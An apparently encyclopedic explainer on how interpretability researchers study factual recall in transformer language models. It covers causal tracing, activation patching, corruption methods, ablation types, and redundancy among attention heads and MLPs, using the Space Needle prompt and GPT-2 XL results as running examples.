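# Causal tracing, ablation and the readability of hidden states in factual recall

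## What happens inside a transformer when it completes a factual sentence?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a capable model gives a high probability to "Seattle". Researchers call this factual recall, since the prompt does not contain the answer and the model has to supply it from parameters learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, study factual recall with two kinds of measurement. They can overwrite an internal vector while the model runs and record how the probability of "Seattle" changes, or they can try to translate the same vector into words or labels. The results can disagree, because overwriting a vector may change the answer even when the vector translates into nothing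 legible, or leave the answer unchanged even when it translates into "Seattle".

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most work on factual recall concerns decoder-only transformers, which only continue a text.

### Facts, tokens and hidden states

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In its running example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the object is Seattle. The prompt expresses the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. The same relation can be worded in many ways ("is located in the city of", "is in downtown"), so an experimenter can check that a finding does not depend on one phrasing. The format leaves out most of what people mean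 by knowledge, such as why the tower is in Seattle, but it reduces the answer to one next token, whose probability is easy to record.

A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two openly available models used in much of the early work, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens each. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the name Pietro Mennea, which splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", making "nea" the last subject token. Answers are split in the same way, so an experiment may score only the start of a name ("Wash" for "Washington"). For simplicity, each word of the Space Needle prompt counts as one token here, so the prompt has eight positions, with "Needle" as the last subject token and "of" as the last token of the prompt.

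The model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. GPT-2 also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The example prompt has 8 tokens, so it produces 8 × 48 = 384 hidden states in the largest GPT-2, which form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each state is a list of numbers, with hundreds in a small model and thousands or more in a large one.

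### The update at each layer

Every layer changes the state at a position by addition:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h_i(l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, and h_i(l−1) is the state at the same position one layer earlier. The output of the layer's attention is a_i(l), and the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) is m_i(l). The starting state h_i(0) is the embedding. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which current models use to rescale the state before it enters the attention or the MLP. Each of these receives a rescaled copy, and its output is added to the original state, so the update is still a sum.

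Attention moves information between positions. As Geva and colleagues point out, no other part of the network does so, and anything about the Space Needle that reaches the position of "of" must have travelled by attention. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For position i, a head computes one vector (the query) from the state at i, and another (the key) from the state at each position j on which it may draw. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant that depends on their length, gives a score for j. A function with the name softmax then converts the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum:

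head_i = Σ_(j ≤ i) A_ij · W_O W_V · h_j(l−1)

W_V and W_O are learned matrices, and a_i(l) is the sum of this expression over all the heads in the layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that the expression has two separable parts. The weights A_ij determine which positions a head reads from, and the product W_O W_V determines what information it reads and in what form it writes that information to its output.

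The condition j ≤ i under the sum is the causal mask, which restricts attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. In practice, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

Because of this restriction, the state at "Needle" depends only on "The", "Space" and "Needle". It is exactly the same whether the sentence continues with "is in the city of" or "was designed by", so it cannot single out the city as the wanted attribute. It can at most hold facts about the tower in general, or material from which later steps derive them. (A prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", does not have this limit.) "Needle" is also the first position whose state can draw on the whole name, which is why researchers study the last subject token so closely. As *Language-Switching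 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, only the last position in the prompt has access to the entire input. The model must combine the subject and relation there if it has not already done so at a position in between.

The MLP works on one position at a time:

m_i(l) = W_out · g(W_in · (h_i(l−1) + a_i(l)))

W_in and W_out are again learned matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Within a layer, the model applies the same MLP separately at every position, so the MLP moves no information between positions. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP's input is h_i(l−1) alone, but the additive update stays the same. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a key-value memory. Each row of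 W_in detects a pattern in the incoming state, and the matching column of W_out is a vector that the MLP adds more strongly the better the pattern fits. On this view, an MLP could respond to a state that encodes the Space Needle by adding a vector that encodes Seattle. This is an interpretation of the algebra, and whether trained models store facts this way must be tested empirically.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

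The state at a position is the sum of the embedding and everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

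Far more neurons communicate through the stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons (the individual values that g produces) as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers have the same number. They therefore expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly, and preferred to study the connections between particular layers.

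After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It normalises the final state at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_T(L)))

where T is the last position, L is the last layer and LN is layer normalisation. The product gives every token a score, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. "Seattle" wins if the final state at "of" lines up with the vector for "Seattle" better than with any other.

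The final state is a sum and W_U is linear, so the logit of "Seattle" is also a sum, if one treats the normalisation as a fixed rescaling. Each attention head and each MLP at the last position contributes one term, which covers only what that component adds directly to the logit. A component can also affect the logit by changing what later components compute. The state at "Needle" can affect it only in this indirect way, because W_U is not applied to that state when the model predicts "Seattle". Attention must first carry information from it to a later position.

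### Two questions about one hidden state

For any state in the grid, such as the one at "Needle" after layer 20, one can ask whether the model would still favour "Seattle" if that state were different, and whether a person can tell what the state holds. Ferrando and colleagues divide the interpretability literature in much the same way, into work that locates the parts responsible for a prediction and work that decodes the information stored in them.

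The architecture alone shows that a state can be readable without influencing the answer, and can influence it without being readable. Applying W_U to the state at "Needle" after the last layer gives the model's prediction for the word after "The Space Needle", so that state is readable. But it can't affect the prediction of "Seattle", because no attention layer remains to carry information from it to the last position. An intermediate state can influence the answer if the matrices of later layers can use it, and nothing in the update equation requires it to resemble the vector for any word.

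A claim that a model represents a property usually needs evidence that a state carries information about the property and separate evidence that the model uses that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a philosophical review, requires both and adds the condition that the state can misrepresent the property, causing errors in the model's output.

Until about 2020, most research on the insides of language models provided evidence only that information was present in them. Its main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that because the probe is trained separately from the model, a good score shows a correlation between the hidden states and the property but does not establish whether the model uses the property. Behavioural tests grade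 a model's answers without tying them to any internal part. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used a technique from causal statistics to connect internal parts to behaviour. They give the example of a drug that causes headaches, which leads patients to take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin, just as part of an input's effect on a model's output can pass through a neuron or an attention head. The technique suits models better than patients because a researcher can rerun the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting a property from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Mueller, Brinkmann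 and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the first hints of the current wave of intervention research to 2017 and 2018, and credit Vig's group with making the approach popular. Meng and colleagues then applied it to factual recall with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and restores single hidden states.

### Causal specificity and opacity

A strong causal effect is easy to obtain. Suppose an experimenter replaces the states at all eight positions after some layer with those from another prompt of the same length, about a tower in Paris. The model will then answer exactly as if it had received the other prompt, since the later layers receive no other input. Mueller and colleagues use this argument to explain why whole layers make poor units of explanation. The effect is as large as possible, but it doesn't show where or how the model handles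 the location of the Space Needle.

A state should also be causally specific, meaning that changing it alters one particular fact or piece of content and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. If a change to the state at "Needle" turns "Seattle" into "Paris", the experimenter can make the same change in prompts about the tower's height or its architect, or in one that begins "The Space Needle is a". If those answers stay the same, the change has affected only the location. If they all shift to fit a Parisian landmark, it has replaced one subject with another, and if the model produces gibberish, it has only disrupted the model. Specificity therefore comes in degrees, and any judgement of it depends on which other behaviours the experimenter checked. Meng and colleagues similarly call an edit to a model's weights specific when unrelated facts remain unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing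 Interventions?* (2024) discusses the worry that an intervention is not selective, meaning that most of its impact may come from damage to properties that correlate with the target.

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into words, labels or scores that a person can interpret. Probes are readouts, as is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate state as though it were the final one. A state is opaque to a readout when nothing in the readout's output explains the state's causal effect. For example, suppose replacing a state changes the city the model names, and a readout of that state returns "tall" and "steel". Those words may be true of the tower without explaining the effect on the city.

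Whether a hidden state looks opaque depends on the readout, because every readout relies on its own assumptions. Inspecting the numbers in a state one by one relies on the assumption that individual coordinates mean something, but Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would change those numbers without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation wouldn't affect the logit lens, since W_U rotates with the state, but the lens relies on the assumption that a state in the middle of the network already has the format of the last layer. A probe doesn't need that assumption, but it requires labelled examples and a researcher who has guessed which property to look for. Belinkov notes that a probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and dataset as well as on the model, and he complains that authors use words such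 as "readability" without defining them. If the logit lens returns nothing useful for the state at "Needle", a probe for cities or countries may still succeed there.

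## How does causal tracing measure the importance of a hidden state?

Causal tracing damages the model's input about the subject, restores one undamaged hidden state, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another. Meng and colleagues designed it to find which of the hundreds of states in the grid matter when a model recalls a fact.

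### The three runs

In the clean run, the model receives an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter saves every hidden state and the probability the model assigns to "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the model looks up the embeddings as usual, and the experimenter adds random noise to those of the subject before the first layer processes them:

h_i(0) → h_i(0) + ε, for every position i in the subject

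Each number in ε is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The distribution's standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings in a sample of text, so the noise largely obscures the original values. The other words keep their embeddings, so the model can still detect that the prompt asks for a city. But it has lost most of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls sharply. Some samples of ε disrupt the prediction more than others, so Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples for each prompt.

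The third run also starts from noisy embeddings. When the computation reaches a chosen position and layer, for instance "Needle" after layer 15, the experimenter replaces the state there with the one from the clean run and lets the model continue. Later layers at "Needle" build on the clean vector, and later positions can attend to it, while the states at "Space" remain corrupted. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state must carry something that helps the model produce the word. Repeating this for every position and layer shows how much restoring each state raises that probability.

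Parts of that map follow from the architecture and don't need an experiment. Restoring the final-layer state at "of" always brings back the clean prediction fully, and restoring the final-layer state at "Needle" never has any effect. The states at words before the subject are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them changes nothing either.

### Total and indirect effect

Let P[o] be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\*[o] its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*,h[o] its probability in the corrupted run with the clean state h restored. The total effect (TE) of the corruption and the indirect effect (IE) of the state are

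TE = P[o] − P\*[o]

IE(h) = P\*,h[o] − P\*[o]

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced the Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. The probability of "Seattle" was .923 in the clean run and .001 after they added noise, so the total effect was .922. Suppose restoring one state at "Needle" raised the probability to .462 (an invented number). The indirect effect of that state would be .462 − .001 = .461. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect to compare facts with different starting probabilities. Here the result is .461 / .922 = .5, meaning that restoring the state recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

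These fractions do not add up to one across the grid. The state at "Needle" after layer 15 contains most of what the state after layer 14 contained, so each may restore half of the answer through the same information. A map of indirect effects therefore doesn't show what share of the answer each state is responsible for.

The definitions come from the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set one component, such as a neuron, to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Causal tracing works the same way, starting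 from the corrupted prompt and inserting a value from the clean one. Mediation analysis also defines a direct effect, which is the influence that bypasses the component. To measure it, the experimenter changes the prompt but holds the component at its old value. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect because they found it noisy and uninformative.

### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, "knew". They counted a fact as known if the model's most likely continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word. This standard is loose, and the correct token's probability without noise averaged only 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

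States with large indirect effects clustered in two places. Meng and colleagues call the cluster in the last layers at the last prompt token the late site, and found it unsurprising because the model is about to make its prediction there. The early site was in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the total effect. The model computes that state before processing any of the relation, so the result suggests that much of the processing involved in recalling a fact happens before the model has information about which fact is needed to complete the prompt.

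Meng and colleagues then restored only the MLP or attention outputs instead of the whole hidden state. Restoring the output of a single layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32. The 6.6 points aren't directly comparable with the 8.7 for the hidden state, because the hidden state includes the output of every earlier layer, not just ten MLPs.

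From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing alone doesn't settle whether the model stores the fact in the weights of those MLPs.

Results for individual prompts also vary considerably around the averages. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Microsoft developed NTFS, the last letter of the name was decisive. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In the last three cases, an early part of the name seems to be enough for the model's guess, whether or not the guess relies on knowledge of the particular person or product. For some prompts, no token of the subject stood out. The decisive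 layer also varies. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and many of them peaked as early as layers 1 to 3 or as late as layers 16 to 20.

### Freezing the MLPs

Restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 5 changes everything the model later computes from it, including the outputs of all the remaining MLPs at that position. The indirect effect therefore mixes what the state contains with what later layers make of it. Meng and colleagues separated these by freezing part of the computation:

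1. They saved the output of every MLP at the chosen token during the corrupted run.
2. They restored one clean hidden state at that token, as in ordinary causal tracing.
3. They forced the later MLPs at that token to add their saved, corrupted outputs, whatever input they now received.

Any recovery that remains must have happened without those MLPs. Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but made little difference in higher layers. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such transition.

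The freezing experiment adds information about the order of processing to the map of indirect effects. Restoring a clean state in a low layer helps only if the MLPs above it can process it. Some layers later, the state already contains the information that attention carries forward. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. The gap between the effects with and without frozen MLPs shrank after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range.

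The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. A frozen run combines a clean state with MLP outputs that the model computed from a garbled name, a mixture that would not occur in ordinary text. Some of the lost effect could come from the corrupted outputs interfering with the clean state rather than from the absence of a computation the model needs.

### Noise or a swapped subject

Noisy embeddings match no word in the vocabulary, so the layers above them receive inputs unlike any in training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one of the same token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Replacement avoids the problem because the corrupted prompt is a normal sentence with its own answer, "Rome". The experimenter then checks whether a state from the original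 run brings back "Paris".

They tested both corruptions on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original work, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. The peak under noise was two to five times as high as with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers were restored.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms in addition to removing information. Their evidence comes from a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads at the last position copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to the correct name. With noise on the second "John", 0.26 went to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring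 the heads in earlier layers that normally direct this attention recovered the answer completely after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean result), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic problems, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

The two corruptions also remove different information, which may explain part of the gap. After a swap, a prompt about the Colosseum still concerns a famous monument in a European capital, so a restored state can add only what distinguishes the two monuments. Noise removes the subject's category as well as its identity, so a state may score well merely because it provides later layers with the information that the subject is a building. A swap is therefore the more demanding test for finding states that are causally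 specific to one fact.

Meng and colleagues had checked several other forms of corruption. Noise of one standard deviation instead of three did so little damage that there was almost nothing to restore. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings gave usable traces, although the effects were smaller. They also extended the noise to the token after the subject, to test whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last one corrupted, and the early site stayed in the same place. This rules out that explanation, but every variant used random noise, so these checks do not answer Zhang and Nanda's concern.

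### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing answer, such as logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). They rescale it so that it equals 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run.

The choice of corruption method and metric changes which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position and added up the effects over all layers. With swapped subjects, the total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, which means the middle tokens had the larger total effect in that last case.

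Softmax makes such disagreements likely. If there are only two possible answers and d is the correct answer's logit minus the other's, the probability of the correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Raising d from −6 to −3 increases this probability from 0.2% to 4.7%. Raising d from 0 to 3 increases it from 50% to 95%, about ten times as much for the same change in logits. Measured by probability, a state therefore appears more important if it raises d when the two answers are close than if it raises d by the same amount when the correct answer is far behind.

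Probability also can't fall below zero. In the Space Needle example, corruption leaves the probability of "Seattle" at .001, so a state that works against the correct answer can't have an indirect effect below −.001, however strongly it suppresses the word. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda detected an attention head that suppresses the correct answer when they measured logit difference, but missed it when they measured probability. However, logit difference requires a specific wrong answer for comparison, and corrupting the input with noise doesn't provide one.

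### Restoring several layers at once

The MLP results of Meng and colleagues depend on restoring ten layers together, and Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers by default. Zhang and Nanda compared joint restoration with restoring one MLP at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Restoring individual MLPs gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

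They offer two possible reasons. Restoring a block of layers keeps corrupted information from entering through any MLP in the block, which restoring a single layer cannot do. The layers may also jointly perform a computation that none of them can complete alone. In either case, a peak at layer 17 reflects the effect of restoring the whole window around it, and isn't evidence that the MLP in layer 17 is special. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

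### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggested that because these models have fewer layers, they have to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two.

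Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts. The LLaMA models resembled GPT-2 XL, with high indirect effects for the early MLPs at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, the early attention layers had notably high effects at that token. These DeepSeek models are LLaMA or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of a larger model, and their results generally resembled those of the family they came from.

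Choe and colleagues also ran a version of the freezing experiment. They chose the attention or MLP layers where the effect was most concentrated, reset those layers to their corrupted outputs, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Early layers that stood out when restored | Effect lost by freezing attention | Effect lost by freezing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
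| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

The experiments gave conflicting results for the two Qwen-based models. Restoring attention outputs had a large effect, but freezing them had almost none. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the many routes through attention, which let information take another path when one is blocked. They put more trust in an ablation experiment, where setting the outputs to zero revealed a strong dependence on early attention. But their table also shows that Qwen-2.5-1.5B loses over four fifths of the effect without the selected MLPs. It is safer to conclude that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen models than in GPT-2 XL, but that MLPs remain essential. The same paper's analysis of the larger Qwen models, in which both contribute, also supports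 this conclusion.

No simple explanation for the difference has emerged. Choe and colleagues wondered whether Qwen models use early attention to assemble names that span several tokens, but the pattern persisted with single-token subjects. MLP size, number of attention heads and vocabulary size did not predict the difference, and LLaMA and Qwen models share the same variant of attention. There are also exceptions within families, such as GPT-2 Large, where early attention contributes noticeably. The restoration and freezing experiments relied on noise and used probability as the measure, so part of the variation in their results could reflect how each model reacts to damaged embeddings. This doubt doesn't apply to the ablation experiment, which added no noise to the subject.

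### What a restored state proves

If restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 15 brings "Seattle" back, that vector is sufficient to recover the right answer in that corrupted run. The words "is in the city of" had clean embeddings throughout, so the vector had this effect in combination with an intact request for a city. The same vector might have less effect if the subject were corrupted by swapping in another tower's name instead of adding noise. The result also does not show that the model needs the state, since a normal run may contain other routes to the answer, and testing for those requires ablation.

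In GPT-2 XL the restored vector consists of 1,600 numbers, and causal tracing replaces all of them together. The vector might already encode the city, or it might identify the tower, with later MLPs deriving the city from that. The freezing experiment suggests that states in low layers work in the second way. An indirect effect of .461 would not distinguish between these cases, or show whether the useful content was spread across the whole vector or lay along a single direction within it.

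## What does removing a component show that restoring it does not?

Causal tracing does not show whether the model needs the state at "Needle" when it processes the prompt normally. To test this, researchers start from a clean run, remove, or ablate, one component of the computation, and measure how much worse the answer gets. The component may be a hidden state, the output of an attention or MLP layer, a single head, or one direction within a vector.

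### Four replacement values

Later layers need some input, so an experimenter can't simply delete a component and has to put another value in its place. Let c(x) be the component's output on prompt x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements, including four that carry no information about x:

- Zero ablation: c(x) → 0
- Mean ablation: c(x) → E[c(X)], the average output over a set of prompts
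- Resample ablation: c(x) → c(x′), the output on another prompt x′ drawn at random
- Optimal ablation: c(x) → a\*, where a\* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

In the last formula, M(X) is the model's normal prediction, M_a(X) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's prediction least on average. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent.

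Zero ablation makes a component add nothing to the residual stream, but this may not be a neutral change, because later layers may rely on something the component adds to every prompt. Suppose that along one direction a component writes 10.5 for American cities and 9.5 for European ones (invented numbers). A difference of 1 distinguishes the two kinds of city, but zero ablation moves the value by about 10. If the two kinds are equally common, mean ablation sets the value to 10 and so moves it by only 0.5.

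Mean ablation assumes that an average vector gives later layers no information. But the average of the vectors for Seattle, Paris and Rome may be unlike any vector the model produces. It also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so if every prompt requires a city as the answer, the average may still encode that requirement. Resample ablation avoids artificial vectors by using one from a different prompt, but this introduces information about that prompt. If the replacement comes from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the probability of "Seattle" may fall because the replacement is evidence for "Paris". The result also depends on which replacement is drawn, so experimenters average the results over many draws.

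Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of useful information and "spoofing" for the damage done by misleading replacements. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different prompt. It can also give later layers a combination they never received in training, such as one head's output for a European capital alongside states that indicate the west coast of the United States. Those layers then respond incoherently, in a way that has little to do with what the component contributed to recalling the fact.

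Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from particular constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. No other replacement that ignores x can do less damage than optimal ablation, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. They compared the methods on the task with John and Mary, known as indirect object identification (IOI). For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling, and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

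Optimal ablation has a lower loss by definition, so these ratios alone don't prove that its ranking of components is better. Li and Janson therefore compared its ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a prompt with different names but otherwise the same words. The optimal ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual one, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The optimal constant still depends on the prompts used to find it. If most of them had the same answer, the constant could favour that answer and make the component look less important than it is.

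### Optimal ablation and factual recall

Li and Janson then used optimal ablation to corrupt the subject in causal tracing. They replaced the embeddings of the subject tokens with a trained constant, which removes the subject entirely, whereas adding noise leaves a trace of the original embeddings. They tested both methods on GPT-2 XL, using facts from Meng and colleagues and similar prompts from later work, with 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise, and 8.7% with the constant.

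The experimenters restored the outputs of five consecutive attention layers at a time, at the last token of the prompt. With the trained constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The important layers therefore stood out much more clearly with the constant. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8% when restored alone, whereas Meng and colleagues had needed windows of ten layers to see an effect.

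The method also changed the results at the subject tokens. With noise, windows of nine attention layers had small positive effects almost everywhere from layer 0 to layer 30, whereas the large effects with the constant were in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

The contrast is sharper partly because of how Li and Janson chose the constants. They trained a separate constant for each component to make the run with that component restored as accurate as possible. The result for layers 30 to 34 is therefore the most those layers could recover with a favourable but uninformative subject. Because this is still a test of restoration, it doesn't show that the model would fail without those layers.

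### Necessity and sufficiency

A constructed example with two components, A and B, shows why restoring and removing can give opposite results. Each component outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 when it is corrupted or ablated. In the OR case, the strength of the answer equals the larger of the two outputs. This could happen if two heads each copy "Seattle" to the last position and one copy is enough. In the AND case, the strength equals the smaller output. This could happen if one component supplies the building's identity, the other supplies the request for a city, and a later MLP produces the answer only when it receives both.

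| Strength of the answer | Clean run | Only A removed | Both corrupted | Both corrupted, A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two components, A and B, form an OR circuit, either one is enough to produce the answer. A is then sufficient but not necessary, so removing it alone changes nothing, while restoring it alone recovers the whole answer. In an AND circuit, both components are needed. A is then necessary but not sufficient, so removing it destroys the answer and restoring it alone has no effect. A researcher who only ablated single components would therefore miss both parts of the OR circuit, and one who only restored single components would miss both parts of the AND circuit.

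Names that span several tokens come close to the AND case. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models who owns Google Street View and corrupted the name by setting its three token embeddings to zero. Restoring any one of them had little effect on the model.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help write the correct name to the output, and eight others can act as backups. In the clean model, the correct name's logit exceeds the competing name's by 2.57. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three primary heads changes this margin by only 0.28. When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Because of this redundancy, single ablations would underestimate the contribution of both groups.

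Testing all pairs would expose two-way redundancy, but it gets expensive. The 48 attention layers and 48 MLPs of GPT-2 XL already form 4,560 pairs at one token position, and redundancy may involve more than two components. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads S and measure which other components become more important as a result:

growth of u = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect with S present

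A backup may do almost nothing while S is present, so it can't be told apart from an irrelevant head in the normal model. Removing S makes the backup more important but not the irrelevant head. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew gave an AUC of 0.941 for finding the eight known backups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the normal model scored 0.665. However, the researcher must already have found a primary set to use this approach.

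### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate what a component itself adds to the logit from what it changes in later components, using two measurements of an ablation:

total effect = logit after removing c, with later components recomputing − clean logit

direct effect = logit after removing c, with all other components held at their clean outputs − clean logit

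Here the total effect is the effect of removing one component, whereas in causal tracing it was the effect of corrupting the whole subject. The direct effect can be measured without an ablation, by applying the unembedding to the component's output at the last position while keeping the normalisation from the clean run. The result is how much the component adds to the logit for "Seattle".

Removing a useful component takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later components, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues tested this in a 32-layer Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. They used factual prompts that the model completed correctly and measured the effect on the logit of its most likely answer. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, one at a time.

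For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect, read through the unembedding, was larger than its total effect, measured by ablation. The two measures correlated poorly except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected if later layers use their output. Surprisingly, removing later layers that contributed strongly to the answer did less harm than their direct effects suggested.

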